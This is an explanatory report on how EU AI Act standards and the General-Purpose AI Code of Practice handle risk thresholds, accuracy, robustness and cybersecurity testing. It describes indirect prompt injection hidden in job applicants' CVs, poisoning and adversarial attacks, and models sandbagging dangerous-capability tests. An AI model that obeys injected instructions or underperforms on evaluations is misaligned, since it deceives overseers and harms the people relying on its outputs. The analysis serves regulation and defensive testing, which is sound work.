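ISO 14971 also lets a manufacturer accept a residual risk that exceeds its criteria if further reduction is not practicable and the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The draft's contents list has no heading for this step. Weighing benefit against risk makes sense for a fracture detector, because the patients who bear the risk also benefit from the product. With a CV sorter, the employer saves time and the wrongly rejected applicant bears the harm. If providers could weigh the time saved against that harm, a large enough saving might justify a lot of unfair rejections.

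### A detector that passes at 90%

The fracture detector passes if it finds at least 90% of the 1,000 fractures in the test set. Of these, 900 come from common scanners, where the detector finds 95%, and 100 come from old scanners, where it finds 50%. It therefore finds 855 + 50 = 905 fractures and passes.

Images from the old scanners contain a tenth of the fractures but account for 50 of the 95 that the detector misses. In a hospital with an old scanner, the detector has a one-in-two chance of finding a patient's fracture, and the overall score does not show this.

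The result also depends on the mix of images. If a share $p$ of the test fractures comes from old scanners, the detector finds

$$0.95(1-p) + 0.50p = 0.95 - 0.45p$$

of them. It passes as long as $p$ is no more than 1/9, or about 11%. The table shows the same detector on four test sets.

| Share of fractures from old scanners | Found per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | Pass |
| 10% | 905 | Pass |
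| 20% | 860 | Fail |
| 40% | 770 | Fail |

A provider that writes its own test plan chooses this mix. It may choose honestly, using images from the hospitals it already works with, which may well have newer equipment. If old scanners supplied only 5% of the fractures, the detector could miss all of them and still pass, because it would find about 902 of the 1,000 fractures, all in images from common scanners.

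An overall pass mark also affects where the company spends its money. With the original mix, raising performance on common scanners by one percentage point finds nine more fractures, while doing so on old scanners finds one. A company slightly below 90% would improve performance on common scanners first, unless a one-point gain on old scanners cost less than a ninth as much. This makes sense if the aim is to find as many fractures as possible and the test mix matches real use, but it leaves patients at some hospitals with a much worse product.

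A pass mark for each group changes which measures the company would choose. To reach 90% on old scanners, the detector has to find 40 more of those 100 fractures. Improving it on the common scanners won't help, but the company can retrain the model on more images from old scanners or narrow the intended purpose to exclude them.

Group pass marks need larger test sets, though, because luck affects small samples more. If a test set has only 100 fractures from old scanners, a detector that would find 85% of such fractures in the long run has about a 10% chance of finding at least 90. If the company could draw five fresh test sets and report only the best result, the chance would rise to about 41%. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires written evidence of test results, which should help an auditor find the other four results if the company kept them.

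The company must also know which scanner produced each image. The researchers in the self-certification study of an emotion-recognition system chose to add the group information that their data lacked. A provider that wants to sell its system might prefer not to collect such information, and it has no reason to if it only has to meet an overall pass mark.

### Redesign or a warning

If the company finds the problem with old scanners, the hierarchy of risk control should influence what it does next. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an overview from a German electrical engineering association, lists the three levels as inherently safe design, protective measures, and information and training for users. Retraining the fracture detector is a design measure. Software that refuses images from old scanners is a protective measure, and a sentence in the manual is user information,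 which VDE describes as the last resort.

Article 9 implies an order of priority among these measures but doesn't state one, so VDE is only partly right when it writes that the article sets none. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a very similar list and requires manufacturers to follow it "in the following order of priority", words that Article 9 omits. But Article 9 does require providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and it reserves controls for risks "that cannot be eliminated". A company that could have retrained its model but only added a warning would therefore find it hard to defend that choice.

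That wording makes no exception for cost, so the company cannot avoid retraining just because it is expensive. It could argue that too few suitable images exist. The draft prEN 18228 tells providers to take into account the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest experimental research. Retraining on more varied images is ordinary practice, so a reviewer could reasonably expect it here. The hierarchy is weaker where no accepted design fix exists. For example, developers can reduce how often a language model invents facts but cannot eliminate this, so providers will turn to controls and warnings much sooner.

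The pass mark can also keep a company from reaching the hierarchy. ISO 14971 does not require a manufacturer to apply risk controls to a risk that already meets its acceptability criteria. If the criterion is detecting 90% of all fractures, the detector meets it and the old scanners need no action. Article 9 is stricter because its duty to reduce risks through design covers the risks the provider has identified, even if they already meet the provider's criteria. If the final risk management standard follows ISO 14971 on this point, a provider could use its own pass mark to avoid a redesign that the law appears to require.

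European regulators have argued before about how much a warning should count toward reducing risk. An annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 instructed manufacturers not to claim any further risk reduction from information given to users. The reasoning was that the law required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, and telling people about a risk does not remove it. But the 2019 edition of the international standard still lists safety information as a way to control risk.

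ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective. The draft of prEN 18228 also has a clause on verifying risk controls, and defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". If the company specifies that the manual must warn about old scanners, anyone can verify this by opening the manual. If it specifies that radiologists must not rely on the detector for images from old scanners, it has to find out what radiologists do. Meeting the second requirement is much better evidence of safety, but verifying it is much more expensive. Unless the detailed clause on verification rules out the first requirement, a company looking for the minimal compliant fix will choose it.

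The hierarchy therefore probably pushes providers toward redesign when the redesign is ordinary practice and a notified body reads the file. When providers assess their own systems, as with CV sorters, a warning will often be enough unless an authority investigates later.

### When narrowing the purpose helps

Excluding old scanners from the intended purpose raises the detector's test score from 90.5% to 95% without changing the software. Whether the exclusion protects patients depends on what happens in hospitals with old scanners.

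Suppose radiologists at those hospitals would find 80 of 100 fractures without the software. If they have come to rely on the detector and look closely only at what it marks, they will find about 50. Blocking the detector would then reduce harm by bringing them back to 80. The block should be easy to build, because medical image files normally record the scanner's make and model.

If the exclusion appears only in the manual, radiologists may carry on as before and still find 50. The narrowing would then leave patients no safer and mainly shift the blame from the provider to the hospital, which has used the product against its instructions.

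Even an effective block can do harm, because some radiologists may read every scan themselves and use the detector only as a second check. If the software's misses are unrelated to theirs, it will catch half of the 20 fractures they overlook, raising the total found from 80 to 90, and blocking it would lose those ten. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because fractures that are hard for a radiologist to see are often hard for software too. But a product with a 50% detection rate can still be useful to a careful doctor, so the provider needs to know how doctors use it before deciding that exclusion is safer.

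The European drafts make it harder to narrow a product's purpose only on paper. Their definition of intended purpose, taken from the AI Act, covers uses described in promotional and sales materials as well as in the instructions. A company therefore cannot exclude old scanners in the manual while its sales team recommends the detector to hospitals that have them. A hospital that sends images from all its scanners through the same system could also easily use the detector on an excluded scanner without meaning to. That could count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the draft of prEN 18228 says can be unintentional, and the company would then have to assess the risk anyway.

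Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the test plan must also suit any foreseeable misuse that the provider has identified. This should keep old scanners in the test, but a company that doesn't identify their use as foreseeable misuse can leave them out, and an auditor would need some knowledge of hospital equipment to object.

### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

Legal scholars were debating this question before the Act became law. Jonas Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) is a detailed commentary on Article 9, written to help providers comply and to inform the future standards. Schuett treats risk management as a process the provider carries out, which includes judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. On this reading, prEN 18228 does roughly what a general standard can by requiring the provider to state its criteria and follow an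 orderly process.

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argue in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement that affects other people, so to be legitimate it needs detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from those affected. They also criticise the Commission's original proposal for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which is unworkable if read strictly because a provider could nearly always do more. They prefer the European Parliament's version, which added reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. The final wording, "technically feasible", is closer to the text they criticise.

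The practical case for letting providers decide is strong. The standard has to cover fracture detectors, CV sorters and exam-scoring software, and no single number would suit them all. A committee would take years to set one for every product, and the provider knows its system best.

A provider that writes its own test gains from a low pass mark, and the people who bear the risk usually have no say in where it is set. For medical devices, notified bodies and hospitals offer some protection because they can compare a manufacturer's criteria with clinical studies and rival products. Letting the provider set the criteria works less well for hiring software, because applicants never see them.

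An acceptable level of risk is also harder to define for fundamental rights than for physical injury. A company can estimate how many missed fractures cause lasting damage, but no comparable scale exists for discrimination or a loss of privacy. VDE points out that the new standard nevertheless requires providers to set criteria for when such violations of fundamental rights are acceptable. The draft of prEN 18228 has an annex on how to establish those criteria, but the annex is informative, which means a provider can comply without following it.

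## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: named tests without fixed pass marks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to keep performing consistently for as long as they are in use. It gives no number for any of the three. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use. The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

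The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable". The committee can therefore describe a test without saying what counts as passing it.

### Two standards without a draft

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together, in Part 2 of a series called prEN 18229. National standards bodies could comment on an early version until 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a listing from Serbia's standards institute. The committee has since rearranged the series. Part 1 now covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both parts and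 lists no draft of either.

The change is easy to miss because DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it describes a transparency standard. A provider who orders the accuracy standard by its title may get the wrong document.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, took just under a year to go from public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, Parts 4 and 5 would have to enter public enquiry around now for the Commission to cite them before the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. Until then, providers can use national guidance such as the accuracy guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guide is not legally binding and still refers readers to the old joint Part 2.

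### Choosing what "accurate" means

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a system's predictions that are right. The AI Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system does the job it was designed to do, so a provider has to decide how to measure that. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what threshold to accept. They argue that each choice is partly a value judgement, because it determines which errors matter and who bears their consequences.

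One of their examples is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 200 people in every 100,000 have melanoma. An app that tells everybody they are healthy is right about the other 99,800, so it also scores 99.8%. A real detector gives each photo a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score is above a cut-off, which the provider can move. The table compares this detector at two cut-offs with the app that tells everybody they are healthy.

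| App | Melanomas found, of 200 | Healthy people flagged, of 99,800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "healthy" | 0 | 0 | 99.80% |
| Detector, high cut-off | 140 | 998 | 98.94% |
| Detector, low cut-off | 180 | 4,990 | 94.99% |

The useless app has the highest accuracy, and the setting that finds the most cancers has the lowest. If the pass mark were 98% accuracy, a provider whose detector used the low cut-off could pass by raising the cut-off. This would take almost no work and no new data, but the detector would miss 40 more melanomas.

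A pass mark based only on the share of melanomas found has the opposite problem. The provider can lower the cut-off until the app passes, since an app that flags everybody finds every melanoma. Preventing this requires a pass mark for each kind of error. If the app had to find at least 90% of melanomas and flag no more than 2% of healthy people, neither setting in the table would pass. If no setting in between passed either, the provider would have to improve the model.

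Someone still has to decide how to weigh the two errors. Moving from the low cut-off to the high one misses 40 more melanomas and avoids 3,992 false alarms, or about 100 for each extra missed melanoma. The high cut-off is therefore better only if a missed melanoma does less harm than about 100 false alarms. Dermatologists could reasonably disagree about whether it does, since false alarms lead to anxiety and unnecessary biopsies. But the accuracy metric gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, which hardly any doctor would accept.

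The choice of data can change a score just as much. Suppose the provider tests the low cut-off on 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, 200 of whom have melanoma. The app flags 180 of them and 40 of the 800 who don't, so 82% of its alarms are correct. Among the general public, the same app flags 180 people with melanoma and 4,990 without, so only 3.5% of its alarms are correct. Article 10 of the Act requires test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, so a provider that sells the app to the public should not rely on the clinic's figure.

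The Act also requires the technical documentation to give accuracy levels both overall and for the relevant persons or groups. This should reveal an app that works worse on dark skin, but it may not reveal a fracture detector that works badly on images from old scanners, because the scanner is not a characteristic of the patient. The requirement sets no minimum for any group, so a provider could report a poor result for one group and still argue that the overall level is appropriate.

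Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard to explain how to select and validate metrics but to let the provider set the threshold, as the draft on risk management does.

### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a system robust means little until the provider has specified which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system has to withstand ("robustness to what").

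The melanoma app shows why the first question matters. Suppose blurred photos make the detector answer "healthy" every time. At the low cut-off, its accuracy then rises from 94.99% to 99.8%. A robustness test based on accuracy would show no loss of performance, while one based on the share of melanomas found would show a fall from 90% to zero.

The answer depends on which errors do the most damage. For a filter that selects videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues prefer a metric that penalises letting harmful videos through, even if the filter also blocks some acceptable ones. For software that detects shoplifters, a shop might accept false alerts in order to catch most thieves. (The people wrongly stopped might disagree, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the shop.)

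Disturbances can be natural, such as blur, bad weather or typing errors, or adversarial, meaning changes designed to make the system fail. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the relevant disturbances depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. A system that reads hospital scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, while a system that reads text may have to cope with typos, substituted words and changes of style.

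Improving one property can damage another. Some training techniques make models more accurate on clean inputs but make certain models easier to attack. A provider that has to meet a strict accuracy mark and a vague robustness requirement will probably favour accuracy.

### How ISO/IEC 24029 tests robustness

The most detailed public text on robustness testing is the international series ISO/IEC 24029, which covers neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. Part 1 is an overview of methods, which Tamponi and colleagues consider highly generic. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which try many inputs and count the failures. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), reached the public-comment stage. None of the three parts gives a presumption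 of conformity with the AI Act.

Under the draft of Part 3, the provider first defines the system's domain (the range of inputs it should handle) and the likely disturbances. In the draft's example, a speech recogniser is designed for the German spoken in Germany, so background noise is a disturbance inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. The provider must state which kind of robustness it is assessing. It must then test disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, since a system might handle noise or a cheap microphone alone but not both together. After release, it must regularly collect data from real use and check the system against the same thresholds.

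The draft requires the provider to set and justify those thresholds before the assessment. It lists factors to consider, such as the task, the context and good practice, but gives no values. A provider that sets no threshold at the start of a project must define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". The provider can therefore measure the system's performance before choosing the threshold it must meet.

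One of the draft's main methods compares performance under normal and disturbed conditions. If the drop is smaller than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. Because the method measures only the drop, a system can pass with poor performance. With a threshold of five percentage points, a system that falls from 95% to 88% fails, while one that falls from 60% to 58% passes despite being worse in both conditions. The app that always answers "healthy" is perfectly robust by this measure, because no disturbance changes its answer. A threshold for the drop is useful only alongside a threshold for performance itself.

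Part 3 also allows a provider to achieve robustness by organisational means, such as detecting a disturbed input and handing over to a person. An app that rejects blurred photos and asks for a better one is safer than one that guesses. But a provider could improve its score by having the app reject every difficult photo. A test should count those rejections, because a user with a shaky hand and an old phone may give up after the third attempt.

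### Why a test score is an upper bound

Suppose a test has $n$ inputs, such as photos, and $D$ is the set of all the disturbances the system should withstand. For input $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the system $f$ succeeds only if it gives that answer under every disturbance $d$ in $D$. The true robust accuracy on these inputs is

$$R(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[f(d(x_i)) = y_i\right].$$

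The bracket counts as 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single harmful disturbance reduces the minimum to 0. A real test can try only a smaller set $T$ of those disturbances. Every input that survives all of $D$ also survives $T$, but some inputs that survive $T$ would fail under a disturbance nobody tried. Therefore

$$R(D) \le R(T).$$

The test score $R(T)$ is an upper bound on the true figure. (A small or unrepresentative set of inputs can also make the score too high or too low, but that is a separate error.)

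Adding disturbances to a test can lower a system's score but never raise it. Suppose the melanoma detector finds 180 of 200 melanomas in clean photos. It finds 170 of them under both blur and dim light, and 150 when the test also includes tilted photos. The provider could report 85% by leaving out the tilt or 75% by including it. A provider that designs its own test therefore has a reason to choose a weak one, and when a buyer compares two providers' scores, the difference may be due more to the tests than to the products.

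The way a test counts failures also matters. One method in the draft of Part 3 uses the percentage of test cases that fail. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 photos under 20 disturbances each and the system fails 1,000 of the 20,000 cases, or 5%. If the same 50 photos fail every time, the system handles the other 950 under all 20 disturbances, so its robust accuracy on this test is 95%. If each photo fails exactly once, the system handles no photo under all 20, so its robust accuracy is zero.

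The average may be the better measure for natural disturbances, because a hospital, for example, wants to know how often bad lighting will cause an error. But an attacker can choose the one disturbance that works, so the worst case matters more for security.

Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures. If one in every 1,000 allowed disturbances makes the system misread a particular photo, 100 random tries have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. The provider would need about 3,000 tries per photo for a 95% chance of finding one. Such rare failures may hardly matter if the disturbances come from ordinary camera noise, but an attacker will search for them.

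ISO/IEC acknowledges in its draft that statistical methods can explore the whole range of inputs and find examples of failure, but cannot provide the guarantee that a formal proof can.

A proof gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that a system gets right under every allowed disturbance. If a provider can prove this for 600 of 1,000 photos, and testing finds a failure on 250 others, the true share lies between 60% and 75%. When the score comes from testing, a provider who tests less thoroughly scores higher because fewer failures are found. A pass mark for the proved share would reverse that incentive, since putting less effort into proofs would lower the score. But proofs are very hard to produce for large models, and they cover only disturbances that someone can define mathematically. Nobody has a useful mathematical definition of every misleading sentence that a person could type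 into a chatbot.

### The cybersecurity draft

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. JTC 21 sent the draft to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The standard supports Article 15(5) of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance.

The draft follows the list of threats in that article. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself or with a ready-made component the provider builds on. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that cause the model to make a mistake. Confidentiality attacks extract private training data or copy the model. The last threat is flaws in the model's own design. For each threat, the draft has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond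 to, resolve and control it.

Clause 11 covers testing, but the free sample from iTeh shows only its headings. Separate headings cover tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another covers composite testing and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. The clause also specifies "life cycle triggers", which presumably determine when a provider has to test again. The last heading is "Acceptance criteria".

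According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. But the contents list shows the acceptance criteria starting on page 39, the same page as the clauses on exploitation and red-team testing and the start of the documentation chapter, so they can hardly take up more than a few lines. That is enough space to tell providers to set their own criteria, but probably not to give pass marks for every type of attack and product.

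A short clause called "Attacker knowledge assumptions" could be more important. An attacker who knows how the system works and how the provider has defended it can find weaknesses that a less informed attacker would miss. In the formula, testing against a less informed attacker means using a smaller $T$, so the score can only stay the same or rise. If the clause lets providers choose the attacker, the easiest way to improve a security score will be to assume one who knows little about the system.

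The draft's introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the standard. Under Principle 3, if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use a different measure that it can justify in its technical documentation. The word "reasonably" suggests that providers can take cost into account, whereas the Act's article on risk management refers only to what is technically feasible. It is also unclear how much weight the principle has. Introductions to standards are not supposed to contain requirements, but this one includes an instruction to apply the document according to its principles.

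Europe already has another AI security standard, EN 304 223, from ETSI, the third of the standards organisations that the EU recognises. ETSI's 16-page *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles across five stages of a system's life (Management Solutions, *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*). The standard grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall, writing for the British government department behind the code, describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable".

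A standard can be called "testable" if an assessor can check whether a company did something, such as run a security test, even if the standard does not specify how well the system must do in the test. The ETSI standard covers everything from design to retirement in 16 pages, which leaves little room for detailed procedures. The British code recommends, but does not require, independent security testers, who would help with the problem of providers choosing weak attackers. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* presents the standard as a strong endorsement of security testing, though HackerOne sells that service.

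The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, divides duties among developers, system operators and data custodians. This is useful because the developer of a model often cannot control how a customer connects it to other software. However, the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, so EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard.

### What a fixed list of attacks rewards

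The maker of a CV sorter built on a language model has to deal with applicants who hide text in their CVs instructing the software to recommend them. The draft standard prEN 18282 calls this indirect prompt injection. Suppose the company's test uses 200 published examples of such attacks, and the sorter must resist 90% of them to pass.

The company could buy a filter that blocks the wordings on the list, or it could redesign the sorter so that the language model only extracts facts such as qualifications and years of experience, and a separate program ranks the applicants. With the redesign, a hidden instruction can influence much less, whatever its wording. The table gives invented but plausible figures, including results for 1,000 manipulated CVs.

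| | Filter | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 6 |
| Published examples resisted | 99% | 92% |
| New wordings resisted | 20% | 92% |
| CVs stopped if 700 use published wordings | 753 | 920 |
| CVs stopped if all use new wordings | 200 | 920 |

Both fixes pass, so a company that only wants to pass buys the filter, which also scores higher. If the pass mark were raised to 95% on the same list, the filter would still pass, but the redesign, which is the better fix, would fail.

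The filter still helps, because many applicants will copy a trick from the internet. While 700 of the 1,000 do so, it stops about three quarters of the attempts. It becomes less effective once they find out that the old wordings no longer work. Defences that passed a fixed list of attacks have often failed once someone adapted the attacks to them.

Training the model on the list also takes little effort, but its value is harder to predict. The model may learn to ignore instructions in CVs generally, or only those that resemble the 200 examples. A test on the same examples cannot show which it has learned. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 addresses this only with a recommendation that providers "should" take care, as far as is practical, to use test data whose content is independent of the training data. Tamponi and colleagues also note that when the test attacks are weak, poor training data can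 make a model trained to resist attacks look more robust than it is.

If the company faces new wordings each time, the filter scores 20% and fails, while the redesign still scores 92% and passes. A varied test rewards fixes that work against a whole class of attacks, such as training on a wide range of examples or giving the system less power to do damage. But the test has to vary more than the wording. If it always hid the instructions in the same part of the CV, it would reward a filter that checks only that part.

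### One pass mark for every product

The argument against setting one acceptable level of risk for all products also applies to accuracy. Part 4 of prEN 18229 will cover every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing from an EU-funded standards project. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates even within many fields. For a CV sorter, it is unclear what counts as a right answer. If the company compares the software's choices with recruiters' past decisions, a sorter that copies the recruiters' prejudices will look accurate.

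The freedom in Principle 3 also has a purpose, because a provider should be able to use a better defence than those the committee knew about without waiting years for a revision. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so a list of attacks fixed in 2020 would have left out one of the main threats to today's language models. Even the 2026 draft has only one undivided clause on threats to generative AI, of about a page, while each of the older types of attack gets several.

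These arguments are convincing against a single number for all products and a closed list of techniques, but less so as a defence of leaving everything to the provider. A committee could specify how much the simulated attacker knows, or require the provider to report which disturbances it tried, without setting any pass mark. Principle 3 could likewise require evidence that a substitute works at least as well as the measure it replaces. As worded, it requires only a justification, which a provider could write well even for a worse technique. For a self-assessed product such as a CV sorter, nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the product goes on sale.

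Tamponi and colleagues propose something between one universal pass mark and none. General standards would define shared terms and principles, while standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks and the best ways to test for them. A shared repository would hold benchmarks, testing methods and lessons from regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Providers could propose new methods, so the repository could change faster than a standard.

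A field-specific standard could solve much of the melanoma problem. Dermatologists, patients and regulators could agree how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer, which no committee could do for all of AI. The repository would also help small companies, which could use an existing test instead of paying to have one developed. But if providers supply the methods, they have a reason to contribute tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to choose which tests to include.

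The repository would probably work better for natural disturbances than for attacks. If providers train their models on a public collection of blurred and badly lit photos, the models should get better at handling real ones, provided the collection is varied enough. But attackers adapt to defences, and they could read the repository too, so its security tests would need constant replacement.

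## General-purpose models: the Code of Practice and shared benchmarks

A model such as Claude or GPT can sort CVs, write software and explain virology, so nobody can assemble one representative set of test cases for it the way the maker of a melanoma app can. The AI Act calls such models general-purpose and has separate rules for them. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

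### A code instead of a standard

Article 40 of the EU AI Act (*Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) allows harmonised standards for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but the ten subjects in the European Commission's standardisation request all concern high-risk systems. In late 2025 the Commission postponed standards for general-purpose models to see first how a code of practice worked. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

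Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the AI Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it does.

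The Code of Practice gives signatories less legal protection than a harmonised standard would, because it creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and promises signatories less paperwork. But if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doubts a lab's tests, the lab cannot rely on a legal presumption that they are sufficient.

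The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

### Who sets the tiers

The Code's safety chapter, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

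For each of these risks, the provider defines "tiers", levels of ability at which a model becomes more dangerous. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The provider describes the safeguards required at each tier and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also include a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable under these criteria.

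The provider therefore sets its own pass mark, as it does under the European risk management draft, but under the Code an authority sees its reasoning. A company that assesses its own CV sorter can keep its file to itself until someone asks for it, whereas a lab that follows the Code must normally give the AI Office an unredacted report by the time the model goes on sale. The report has to include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the lab to show only its model's best behaviour.

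It is less certain whether the AI Office can check what it receives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and figures on computing power. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter had already asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

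### Tests that a lab would like to fail

Unlike most tests with a pass mark, tests for dangerous abilities give a lab a reason to want a low score, because a model that reaches a higher tier needs more safeguards. The easiest way to get a low score is to test with little effort, giving the model a single attempt, few tools and little time. The model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

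The safety chapter therefore specifies in detail how thoroughly providers must test their models. Tests must measure what they are meant to measure, and the results must be reproducible and hold outside the test. Providers must use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Elicitation must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. Where appropriate, testers get a version with the fewest safeguards, since refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do.

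The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight labs' practices with these requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it used flexible limits on how much text the model could process in cyber tests and based some weapons test results on five attempts per question, both of which make a high score more likely.

A "state of the art" standard for elicitation gets stricter as techniques improve, whereas a fixed number of attempts would soon be out of date. But a lab that invents a better technique makes its own model look more dangerous and obliges its competitors to catch up, so on purely commercial grounds no lab would want to go first.

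Outside testers have less reason than the lab to test a model lightly. The chapter requires labs to use qualified independent evaluators unless they can't find any despite an early search, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exemption applies only if the new model scores no higher than the older one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The lab must also have identified no new way the model could cause harm and know of no other reason to think it more dangerous.

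This exemption saves a lot of duplicate work on minor updates, but it also gives a lab another reason to want a low score, in this case on a quick test. The chapter applies its elicitation rules to these tests too, but a model that does no better at answering questions may still be much better at carrying out a long task. Small increases could add up if each exempted model became the point of comparison for the next. The wording seems to prevent this by requiring the older model to have gone through the full assessment. However, models that were on sale before the Code came out can also be used for comparison without a full assessment, if the lab knows enough about them and has no reason to consider them unsafe.

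### Safeguards that followed from a test

No lab with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate names a mitigation that it adopted because of the audit, but examples of mitigations adopted because of capability thresholds are easy to find.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as CB-1 too, and the lab gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models.

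Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, Fable passed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the lab acknowledged they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

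OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many tests by the level they help to assess. The GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and the larger model, Astra, is also High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. Critical was the top level in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. If it still is, OpenAI needs a higher tier for cybersecurity, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

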